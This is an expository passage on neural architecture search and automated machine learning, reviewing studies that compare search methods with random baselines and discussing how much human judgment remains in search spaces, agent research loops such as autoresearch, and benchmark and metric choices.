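It is hard to know whether a search of $10^{18}$ architectures missed a better one. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested searches in small spaces as well, where the quality of every design was known.

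Yu and colleagues began with full-sized search spaces, running each search ten times and training ten random designs for comparison. One task was to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank (PTB), a standard collection of text. They measured performance by perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Random designs averaged 60.13, ENAS 59.88, DARTS 60.61 and NAO 61.99. On CIFAR-10, random designs averaged about 96.5% accuracy, the same three methods between 96.6% and 96.9%, and a fourth, BayesNAS, 96.0%. They concluded that the searches perform about as well as a random policy. The differences were indeed small, but the leads of ENAS and NAO over random designs on CIFAR-10 were statistically significant in their own tests (p = 0.01 or less).

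For a small space with known scores, Yu and colleagues used *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019), a dataset built by training each of about 423,000 designs three times on CIFAR-10. Most of these designs score above 90%. The best averages 94.32%, compared with 93.12% for a cell modeled on ResNet. Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.84 points across the space, about 25 times the figure for the 214 DARTS designs, so a search here has room to improve on random choice.

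The searches mostly failed to find it. In ten runs, NAO's best design ranked about 19,500th, DARTS's about 57,000th and ENAS's about 97,000th. We can use the formula above to compare these ranks with random search. NAO's best design was in the top 4.6%, so the probability that ten random draws would all have done worse is (1 − 0.046)¹⁰ ≈ 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.24 for DARTS and 0.07 for ENAS.

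Yu and colleagues traced the failure to *weight sharing*, the shortcut that made these methods fast. The program trains one large network that contains every candidate, and each candidate uses that network's weights instead of being trained separately. The resulting scores ranked candidates poorly. In the largest version of this space, tau between the shared-weight ranking and the true one averaged only 0.195. When Yu and colleagues gave ENAS and NAO the true scores instead, their best designs rose to about 4,600th and 3,500th, and their chances of beating ten random draws rose to 0.90 and 0.92.

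So the search strategies worked once they had reliable scores, which normally require training every candidate separately. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) supports this diagnosis. It compared weight sharing with random search on the same dataset and found that weight sharing only rarely helped significantly. The result also fits the idea that human knowledge in a search space mainly saves computation. People had filled the space with good designs, which hid the weakness of a search that used little computation.

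Random search has limits here too. The best of 2,000 random draws should rank around 210th among all the designs. Ying and colleagues estimate that each draw has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting one of the dozen or so top designs, so 2,000 draws have only about a 4% chance of finding one.

### Random search with a fair budget

Earlier NAS papers had tried only a few random designs. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 8 random designs on PTB and the best of 24 on CIFAR-10, which should reach only the top 11% and the top 4% of the search space, respectively. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS and tested two versions of it.

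The simpler version uses early stopping. It trains random designs briefly, trains the best quarter of them four times as long, and repeats. Because it spends little time on poor designs, it was able to consider more than 300 designs on PTB and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The other version uses weight sharing. It trains the shared weights on random designs, then uses them to score thousands more random designs and keeps the best.

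| Method | PTB perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as Liu and colleagues ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS as Li and Talwalkar reran it | 55.9 | 2.78% |

The perplexity of 55.5 was a record for architecture search on PTB, although a human-designed network did better, at 54.4. The record was also partly luck, since Li and Talwalkar got 56.5 when they repeated the search with new seeds. Six runs of the same method on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92% error. They could not tell how lucky other published results had been, because none of the 12 papers that had introduced search methods at major conferences since 2018 came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

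These results count against complicated search strategies, but they are weak evidence that human judgment was relocated. Random search still tests hundreds or thousands of designs without a person's help, and most of the improvement in the table came from testing more designs and scoring them more efficiently. But it still needed some human judgment. Li and Talwalkar adjusted the weight-sharing version in stages, changing settings such as the number of epochs and network size, and the average error across trials on CIFAR-10 fell from 3.45% to 3.03%.

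### Searches that beat random choice

Directed search does better than random search when given enough computation. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search in the same search space with the same training code. They ran each method five times. Each run trained 20,000 small networks on CIFAR-10 and used 450 graphics processors for about a week.

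Real and colleagues' evolutionary method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. It picks 25 at random, copies the most accurate of these with one small random change, trains the copy, adds it to the population and discards the oldest member. Evolution and reinforcement learning both found more accurate networks than random search did, and evolution found them sooner than reinforcement learning. After the researchers enlarged the best networks from each method, the evolved networks were still more accurate than those from random search that used a similar amount of computation.

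Twenty thousand random draws should reach the top 0.005% of a space, which suggests that the evolved designs were rarer still. All three methods trained each candidate separately, so they avoided the problem that Yu and colleagues later found. But they searched a space that people had built for an earlier project, and people also set the size of the final networks.

Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, varied how much of the search space people had tuned. They used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and required every network to run within a fixed time. Their method, TuNAS, uses weight sharing, with extra steps to train the shared weights well. One run takes about as much computation as training 15 to 30 random designs. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

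| Search space | Possible designs | One random design | Best of 250 random designs | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | $10^{21}$ | 74.1 | 75.6 | 76.3 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | $10^{28}$ | 72.1 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | $10^{43}$ | 71.7 | 74.9 | 76.6 |

In the smallest space, people had fixed the number of filters in each layer, using values close to those from an earlier and more expensive search. The enlarged space left these numbers to TuNAS. Random designs became 2 points worse, as one would expect without the tuned values, while the TuNAS designs stayed about as good. For this one choice the program did the work, and no comparable human choice seems to have replaced it, although people still wrote the list of allowed sizes. (The third space has a stricter time limit and newer components, so only comparisons within its row are meaningful.)

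Bender and colleagues also found that training explained part of the progress that earlier papers had credited to architecture. In published results, the ProxylessNAS network beat MobileNetV2, a hand-tuned network, by 2.6 points on ImageNet. When Bender and colleagues trained both networks the same way, the gap was 1.6 points. The ProxylessNAS network was also slightly slower, so even the smaller gap slightly overstates its advantage.

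These experiments therefore disagree less than they seem to. White and colleagues report in their survey that random search does surprisingly well in several studies but poorly in large spaces. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) adds that the successful random methods drew from spaces already known to yield good architectures. The more people have narrowed a space, the less a search can add. Researchers have since tried to build spaces with less human engineering.

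### AI-driven search against simple baselines

Apart from the work on ImageNet, these experiments used small image and text tasks, and all date from 2018 to 2020. In newer systems, a language model often searches by writing and revising programs. In *code evolution*, the system shows the model some of its earlier programs, asks for better ones, tests the results and repeats. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared several such systems with two much simpler procedures. One asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other works in rounds and shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round, without favoring the better ones.

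Independent sampling matched or beat the open-source system ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six, with a budget of $20 per problem. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so a difference on any one problem may be luck. Both simple procedures beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming tasks in combinatorial optimization. The team also tried ten machine learning competitions, which are closer to a model designer's work. Sampling in rounds beat AIDE, a system made for such competitions, on six of them, while independent sampling beat it on only two, so some feedback from earlier attempts evidently helps with this kind of work.

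The human part of the setup often mattered more than the choice of system. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. With this prompt, the system found the best packing known from earlier ShinkaEvolve work in all three runs. Without most of the hints, it did so in one run of three.

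On another problem, called the uncertainty inequality, the goal was to lower a bound of 0.3523, and every method lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. Every method then reached 0.3482, so the new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the original search had.

The method of scoring candidates also mattered. Gideoni and colleagues had the systems design *scaffolds*, scripts that call a language model several times to answer a question, in this case from a mathematics competition. The scaffolds the systems picked lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the following year's questions. They did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which lost only about 5 points. The systems had tested each scaffold on so few questions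 that they mostly selected lucky ones. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising scaffolds more thoroughly before choosing, independent sampling found one about as good as a vote among ten answers.

Even a language model's first attempt is an informed guess, unlike a random draw from the DARTS space, because the model has learned from a vast amount of existing code what a sensible program looks like. A tie between sampling and evolution therefore shows that the evolutionary procedure adds little, but not how much of the remaining credit belongs to the model and how much to the people who wrote the problem, the prompt and the scoring rule.

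The small budgets are probably not the whole explanation. In a later study of mathematical proofs, cited by Gideoni and colleagues, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) found a very simple procedure competitive at hundreds of dollars per experiment. Whether people will keep supplying the formulation is more uncertain. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the inequality themselves and did not test whether a language model could have done it. Their main model, Gemini 2.5, dates from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

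## Experiments that reduce the human part of the search space

Some researchers tried to remove their own assumptions from the search space. The larger space contains more designs to discover, but also far more bad candidates to test.

### Learning algorithms from high-school mathematics

Of these experiments, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the human part of the search space the most. Earlier architecture searches arranged expert-designed layers and trained the resulting network with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight contributed to an error. AutoML-Zero starts without either, and builds programs from simple instructions, such as "multiply a scalar with a vector", that act on a small memory. The researchers allowed 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, and excluded derivatives and all machine learning concepts.

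Each program has three parts. *Setup* runs once and can store starting values. *Predict* reads an example and writes a prediction to a fixed place in memory. *Learn* then receives the correct answer and can change the stored values. To score a program, the system alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on held-back examples and measures the error.

The search uses the same evolutionary method as the 2018 search for image classifiers by Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, but it begins with a population of empty programs. Each random change can add or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole part of the program, or alter one argument of an instruction.

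Good programs were extremely rare. On linear regression, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, only about 1 random program in $10^7$ did better than a hand-written one, even after the researchers had limited the programs to the necessary operations and fixed their length to match a known solution. On other simple tasks the rate was as low as 1 in $10^{12}$. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

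The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation. Real and colleagues generated data with small "teacher" networks that had random weights, then searched for programs that could reproduce the data. With one teacher, the evolved program contained the teacher's weights. With 100 different teachers that no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network together with the code to train it by backpropagation. But for this experiment the researchers limited the search to operations that such networks use, so people had already removed most of the unhelpful options.

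The main experiment used nearly all of the available operations. The task was to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, with each image compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers. Ten thousand processes ran for about five days, which at the reported speeds is enough for roughly 10 trillion programs, many of them duplicates. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy on full-size images, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. The program added noise to its inputs, normalized its gradients and accumulated its weights during training, all close to techniques people had already invented.

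The program evolved from almost nothing did much worse than random designs from the DARTS space, which experts had built. Those designs averaged 97% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a harder problem than the evolved program's task of telling two classes apart.

Some human assumptions also remained. The programs handle one example at a time and have no loops, so they can't express convolutions or methods that work on batches of examples. People also had new work to do after the search. An evolved program might set its learning rate with an expression that happened to give a good value on the search tasks and nowhere else. Real and colleagues had to find such expressions and replace them with tunable constants, which they describe as time-consuming.

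### A program that narrows the space

*AutoSpace* kept more structure and automated the narrowing of the search space. It builds networks from cells with six possible inner connections, each of which can hold one of five operations. Each cell also has three possible widths and two ways to combine its outputs, so there are $5^6 \times 3 \times 2 = 93{,}750$ possible cells. Each of the 21 layers can use a different cell, so the space contains about $10^{104}$ networks before narrowing.

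The program trains one large network in which every layer runs several candidate cells side by side. It learns a score for each cell during training, mutates the high-scoring cells and repeats. An ordinary architecture search then chooses from the best cells in each layer.

On ImageNet, evolution run directly on the open space found a network with 73.7% accuracy. A search of a hand-made space, built from variants of one expert-designed block, reached 74.9%, and the same search method reached 75.8% in the space that the program had narrowed. Removing the human assumptions therefore made the result worse until another program replaced them. (The search of the open space also used a different search method, which may explain part of its deficit.)

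The experiment also measured how much computation one piece of prior knowledge saved. For the first half of the run, the program rejected any mutated cell that differed too much from a reference cell already known to work well. This reduced the time needed to find the space from 5,000 processor-hours to 960. The ordinary search that followed took another 200.

People finished the best model by hand. They noticed that the search picked one cell more often than any other, and they used it in every layer of a network modeled on EfficientNet-B0, a strong earlier design. This network reached 77.8%, compared with 77.5% for the best network the search assembled itself, but it needed about 10% more computation.

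### Random wiring and deliberate design

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, removed human choices about wiring without using a search. They generated random graphs of nodes and links with three classical methods from graph theory, the simplest of which links each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. They then turned each graph into a neural network in which the links carry data and every node performs the same kind of convolution.

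Three networks from the best formula scored 79.1%, 79.1% and 79.0% on ImageNet, against 77.1% for the hand-designed ResNet-50, which needs a similar amount of computation. Accuracy varied little among networks from the same formula but differed clearly between formulas. By the sensitivity measure, the person's choice of formula mattered more than which network the formula produced.

Xie and colleagues concluded that "machine learning has not been automated" and that human design had shifted "from network engineering to network generator engineering". Their results support the claim that the generator matters, but they are weaker evidence that choosing one takes much judgment. All three formulas already existed in graph theory, and a program could have tested them and kept the best. People probably contributed more through the parts of the design that stayed fixed, including the convolution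 in each node and the division into stages that shrink the image while adding channels.

In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research made designing the search space an explicit job for people. They describe the process as similar to classic manual design "but elevated to the design space level". People study populations of networks and refine the space, instead of refining one network. They found that in good networks, layer width increases linearly with depth, with the widths rounded so that they rise in a few steps. Under comparable training and computation, networks from the resulting space, RegNet, outperformed the EfficientNet models and ran up to five times faster on graphics processors.

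This is good evidence that people can still contribute to the design of the search space. Here they contributed a short rule that others can reuse without repeating the study, though finding it may have taken a lot of computation. *AutoSpace* estimates that an earlier method from the same laboratory needed 25,000 processor-hours to evaluate a space once, because it trained 50,000 networks.

### Lion and the people who simplified it

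Researchers have also searched for better *optimizers*, the rules that turn a gradient (the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error) into a change in the weights. People designed AdamW, the standard optimizer for large networks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a replacement among programs built from 45 common mathematical functions.

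"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" started its evolutionary search from copies of AdamW rather than from empty programs, because the best of 2 million random programs tried on a task that needed little compute was still far worse than AdamW. The full search took about 3,000 days of processor time on Google's TPU chips.

The search ran on small proxy tasks that took at most 20 minutes on one chip, but the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. Programs often kept improving on the proxy tasks while getting worse on a larger one, and in half of 50 runs this began early. So Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline.

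About 70% of the statements in an evolved program had no effect, and software removed them automatically. The chosen program still had twelve steps. People then reduced it to six:

| Discovered program | What people did |
|---|---|
| Limits the size of the gradient, then takes its arcsine | Deleted both steps, since results got no worse |
| Squares a number, takes the root, and divides the number by it | Replaced the three steps with one that keeps only the sign |
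| Computes a hyperbolic cosine | Deleted it, since a later step overwrites the result |
| Updates a running average in two steps, with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Used a single constant, 0.99 |

They named the result Lion. With gradient $g$, running average $m$, weights $w$, learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$ (which shrinks the weights slightly), it is:

$$u = \operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

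In the last row of the table, a person's rounding changed a setting that the search had found. Multiplying the discovered constants gives 0.899 × 1.109 ≈ 0.997, so the evolved program averaged gradients over roughly 330 steps (1/0.003), while Lion averages over about 100.

Lion raised the accuracy of one image model trained on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, and Google adopted it in a system that predicts clicks on search ads. On some large text and image-text datasets, however, the difference between Lion and AdamW was not statistically significant. Lion also needs a smaller learning rate and a larger weight decay than AdamW, so users who switch have to retune both.

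*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, points out that an update rule found on small tasks will transfer only if those tasks resemble full-scale training in the ways that matter. Chen and colleagues chose the proxy tasks and the larger tests to address this. People no longer had to derive the update rule, but they still decided what the optimizer had to be good at.

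### A learning rule trained on games

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and its update rule determines how it changes in response. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) learned such a rule from toy environments, and it achieved non-trivial scores on Atari games that were not used to train it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this on a much larger scale with a system called DiscoRL.

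DiscoRL's rule for updating agents is a neural network that starts with random weights. Many agents play different games, and all of them use this network to update themselves. The system measures how well they perform, calculates how changing the rule would have improved their performance, and adjusts it accordingly. The agents also make predictions whose meaning the researchers did not specify in advance. After training, some of these predictions anticipated large rewards.

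One version of the rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, came from 103 games in three collections. Both also worked in games outside their training sets, and the rule improved when the researchers added more varied and complex games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes the rule as matching or surpassing human-designed rules on several benchmarks. Here a machine did work that researchers had done by hand over many years.

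Human designers made those games, deciding what to reward and how difficult each task should be. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested whether random games could replace the designed ones. Each game is a neural network with random weights that turns the current state and one of four actions into the next state. Half of the reward depends on agreeing with a random strategy, and the other half on a random score for the next state. Gaspard kept only games on which a standard algorithm learned to beat simple fixed patterns of action, and trained a rule on sixteen of them.

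The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games in the study. On four new random games, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a well-known human-designed algorithm. It did worse on six human-designed games. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
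| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

It is too early to conclude that learning rules need human-made games. Gaspard trained one rule for about 225 million steps, whereas Disco57 took about 34 billion, roughly 150 times as many. DiscoRL's agents also learned from images, which takes more experience. But the randomly generated games always lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, while in Acrobot an agent has to build up momentum before it achieves anything. Gaspard suggests that the generated games may include few problems of that kind. If so, someone has to notice what is missing and change the generator, which again requires a judgment about what the rule is for.

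### Language models instead of a menu

A language model can propose changes to a program without a hand-written list of possible changes. Searches that use language models usually test tens of candidates, whereas a single run of the search for Lion tested about 30,000. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with other ways of finding learning rules. They found that language models could discover effective rules with few tests, provided the search began with a good existing algorithm.

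AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, applies code evolution to programs in general. ASI-Arch, also from 2025, used language models in a similar way to propose network architectures. AlphaEvolve's user no longer lists operations or connections, but *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user typically supplies the evaluator that scores the programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the process still begins with a programmer who supplies expert instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator.

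These inputs can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions. Often they could work out what to ask for only after seeing what the system did with an earlier request.

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a very small version of such a loop for training language models. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and nobody edits it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, and an AI agent can change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes for the agent. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the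 change if the model predicts unseen text better. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the code, describes the human's job as shifting from writing Python to writing the instructions.

Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* lists the 15 changes that the agent kept from a series of 83 experiments. Most adjusted numbers, such as learning rates, the number of layers and how much earlier text the model uses. One halved the amount of data processed per step so that more steps would fit into five minutes, which shows that a change's value can depend on a time limit set by a person. In a longer run of about 700 experiments, according to the software company Verdent, the agent found 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

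Others have since used similar loops more widely. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved three different training programs with no human intervention during the search, though the agents did not control the measurement. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) used a loop to design models that are easier to interpret. Repeating its experiments with Claude Code, one of the agents, would cost about three months of a $100 subscription. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of loop works for any task with a fast metric that software can compute. For such tasks, an agent can now do much of the trial and error that engineers used to do.

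### Whether the judgment is now in the training data

AutoML-Zero could search trillions of programs in a run and produced a small classifier. Karpathy's agent found 20 useful changes in 700 attempts on a much more complex program. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the agent had the advantages of starting from code that an expert had tuned and using a language model trained on a great deal of human code.

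It is therefore partly right to say that the human judgment in the search space moved into the training data. The proposals surely depend on what people wrote, but almost none of those people were writing to guide this search, and reusing their work takes no additional expert time. Where an agent can edit the code directly, experts largely no longer need to spend time listing candidate designs. The results may still be as sensitive as ever to earlier human choices, which are now millions of small ones that nobody can list.

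These experiments can't show how strong that dependence is. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) observes that when people build a research procedure around an agent, the procedure's contribution is hard to separate from the agent's ability, and the training data's contribution is even harder to separate. The adjustments that Karpathy's agent kept may have been small because language models stay close to what people have already tried, or just because of the five-minute limit and a starting program with little left to fix. One test would be to remove every trace of a known technique from a model's training data and see whether the model could still invent it, as AutoML-Zero rediscovered backpropagation.

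People also still decide which parts of the system an agent may change. In autoresearch, the agent can rewrite the whole model but can't choose better training data or a different measure of success. Setting that boundary takes one sentence in the instructions, far less work than designing a cell for DARTS, but it rules out any improvement that depends on changing the data.

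## Studies of metrics and benchmarks as design decisions

Karpathy's agent could not change the score. Whoever writes a fixed score like this helps decide which design will win, even if everything after that is automatic, so the score is less neutral than it can look.

### One exponent in MnasNet

In *MnasNet* (2018), a team at Google searched for image classifiers that run quickly on a phone. They gave each candidate network $m$ the score

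$$R(m) = ACC(m) \times \left[\frac{LAT(m)}{T}\right]^{w}$$

where $ACC$ is accuracy, $LAT$ is latency (the time the phone needs to process an image) and $T$ is a target latency, which the team set at 75 milliseconds. The exponent $w$ is zero or negative and sets how heavily slowness counts.

Two networks from the same search show the effect of $w$. After full training, A1 reached 75.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a latency of 78 ms, and A3 reached 76.7% with 103 ms.

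| Exponent $w$ | Score of A1 | Score of A3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.752 | 0.767 | A3 |
| −0.05 | 0.751 | 0.755 | A3 |
| −0.07 | 0.7499 | 0.7502 | A3, barely |
| −0.10 | 0.749 | 0.743 | A1 |
| −1 | 0.723 | 0.558 | A1 |

The networks and the search are the same in every row. The winner changes at $w = \ln(75.2/76.7)/\ln(103/78) \approx -0.071$, so the two networks are nearly tied at the team's value of −0.07.

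The team intended this near-tie. They noticed that doubling a network's latency usually raises its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, so they solved $1.05 \times 2^{w} = 1$ for $w$. The exponent therefore reflects the trade-off that networks typically offer, not how much a phone's owner minds waiting. The team left that question until after the search, when they picked three networks with different speeds.

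The 75 ms target, $T$, can't change which of two networks scores higher, because the team used the same $w$ above and below it, so $T$ multiplies every score by the same factor. The search still sampled many networks near 75 ms, possibly because the team had built the search space around MobileNetV2, which takes 75 ms.

The team also changed the score in a real search. An earlier search for accuracy alone had produced a network with 74.0% accuracy and a latency of 183 ms. Adding latency to the score, with the search space unchanged, reduced latency to 100 ms but lowered accuracy to 72.0%. Switching to their new search space as well improved both, to 75.2% and 78 ms.

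Someone also had to decide how to measure speed. Earlier searches had counted arithmetic operations instead of timing the network. The first MobileNet and NASNet, a network from an automated search, need about the same number of operations per image (575 and 564 million), but on the same phone they took 113 and 183 ms. The MnasNet team therefore timed every candidate network on real phones.

### Search methods away from photographs

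A score depends on the dataset as much as on the formula. According to White and colleagues, the most popular metrics in early NAS research were accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. To test whether methods developed on these photographs work on other data, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) assembled ten tasks in *NAS-Bench-360*, with between about 1,000 and 1 million examples each. CIFAR-100 was the familiar one, and others involved muscle signals, heart recordings, DNA sequences and fluid flow.

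They compared architecture search with a Wide ResNet, a standard image network, trained either with its default settings or with settings tuned on the same computing budget as DARTS. The version of DARTS they ran was a refined one called GAEA. The table's last column gives results for networks that specialists designed for each task. All figures are errors averaged over three runs, so lower is better.

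| Task | Wide ResNet, default | Wide ResNet, tuned | DARTS | Expert design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 23.4 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| Images projected onto a sphere | 85.8 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 67.4 |
| Fluid flow | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Distances within proteins | 3.84 | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Cosmic rays in telescope images | 0.245 | 0.251 | 0.229 | 0.127 |

DARTS did well on several unfamiliar tasks and beat the specialists on two of these five. Across all ten tasks, its median improvement over the default Wide ResNet was 14.6%. But it failed badly at recognizing hand gestures from muscle signals, where its error was 17.7%, compared with 6.8% for the default network. It also failed at classifying sounds, where DenseNAS, a search method that needs less computing power, did best. DenseNAS had little or no advantage over the default network overall, so Tu and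 colleagues advise people with little computing power not to search at all.

The methods transfer, but unreliably, so users need a way to notice when one has failed. Running a plain network alongside the search would have exposed the failure on gestures, but someone has to think of making that comparison.

Tu and colleagues also tested whether the same designs do well on different tasks. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) had defined a small search space of 15,625 designs and tested each one on three image datasets. Tu and colleagues trained all of these designs on two new tasks, one involving gestures and the other fluid flow. The rankings agreed closely among the image datasets, but the ranking on CIFAR-100 was uncorrelated with the rankings on the two new tasks. They trained each design only once per task, and chance variation in training weakens any correlation. This is probably not the main cause,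 though, because the operations that helped most also differed sharply between tasks. In this space, which architecture performs best depends largely on the choice of dataset.

### Tables that everyone searches

NAS-Bench-201 is a *tabular benchmark*, a lookup table with the results of every design in a search space. The first tabular benchmark was NAS-Bench-101, on which Yu and colleagues found that weight sharing misled the search. The creators of NAS-Bench-101 trained every design repeatedly, for four durations. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that this produced more than 5 million trained models. It took about 120 years of processor time on Google's TPU chips, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021).

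Other researchers can now look up a design in milliseconds. Ying and colleagues wanted to make the research accessible to people without large computers, and Kyriakides and Margaritis list this as the main benefit of such tables. The tables also make comparisons fairer, because everyone uses the same training code.

But everyone who uses the table also inherits its creators' choice of CIFAR-10, three types of operation and one training pipeline. A researcher with the table can test a thousand search strategies in an afternoon, but can't find out whether a different type of operation or kind of data augmentation would have changed the ranking. By the sensitivity measure, the table holds the human part of the design constant, so researchers can study only the differences between programs.

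*NAS-Bench-Suite* (Mehta, White and colleagues, 2022) measured how much conclusions about search methods depend on the choice of benchmark. The study ran five methods with default settings on 25 combinations of search space and dataset, covering images, speech and text, and ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 5. One of the methods, local search, tries small changes to the best design so far. Two others, BANANAS and NPENAS, use a learned model to predict which designs are worth testing.

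| Method | Average rank on NAS-Bench-101 and 201 | Average rank on the other 21 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Local search | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| NPENAS | 2.50 | 3.87 |
| Regularized evolution | 3.00 | 2.11 |
| BANANAS | 3.50 | 2.83 |
| Random search | 4.50 | 3.06 |

A researcher who looked only at the two popular tables would pick local search over random search, but random search did slightly better on the other combinations. Tuning didn't solve the problem, because settings tuned on one search space often made a method significantly worse on another. Mehta and colleagues could run this comparison with little compute only because other researchers had built more tables, so the remedy for a narrow benchmark was more benchmarks, each with its own fixed choices.

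### How few datasets the field uses

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied how machine learning researchers as a whole choose datasets. They used Papers With Code, a catalog that links papers to the datasets they use, and analyzed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. If a task has $n$ datasets and papers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, with an average of $\bar{x}$, it is

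$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with four datasets would have this coefficient if papers used one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The rise was weaker in language research.

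Many papers also borrowed datasets made for other purposes. Among tasks on methodology, a category that includes AutoML, the median share of papers using borrowed datasets was 74%. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

Bibliometric counts like these can show that a few people's choices affect a great many papers, but not how much judgment went into each use. A researcher who compares ten datasets and settles on CIFAR-10 leaves the same record as one who copies the choice from the last paper. The counts also don't show whether other data would have changed the results. Koch and colleagues mention good reasons for concentrating on a few datasets, including the high cost of large datasets and the need for a common standard.

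Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) addressed that last question directly in *The Benchmark Lottery*. SuperGLUE ranks models by their average score on eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the averages of about 55 models for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Rankings also varied by task for 32 image models tested on 19 tasks, where the ranking on a single task had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking.

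"Lottery" slightly overstates the SuperGLUE result. If the winner for each choice of tasks had been random, we would expect about 40 different winners, or somewhat fewer because the choices overlap, but there were only 6. The benchmark separated the strong models from the weak ones, and the choice of tasks then determined which strong model came first. Published claims to be the best are usually about this less stable comparison among strong models.

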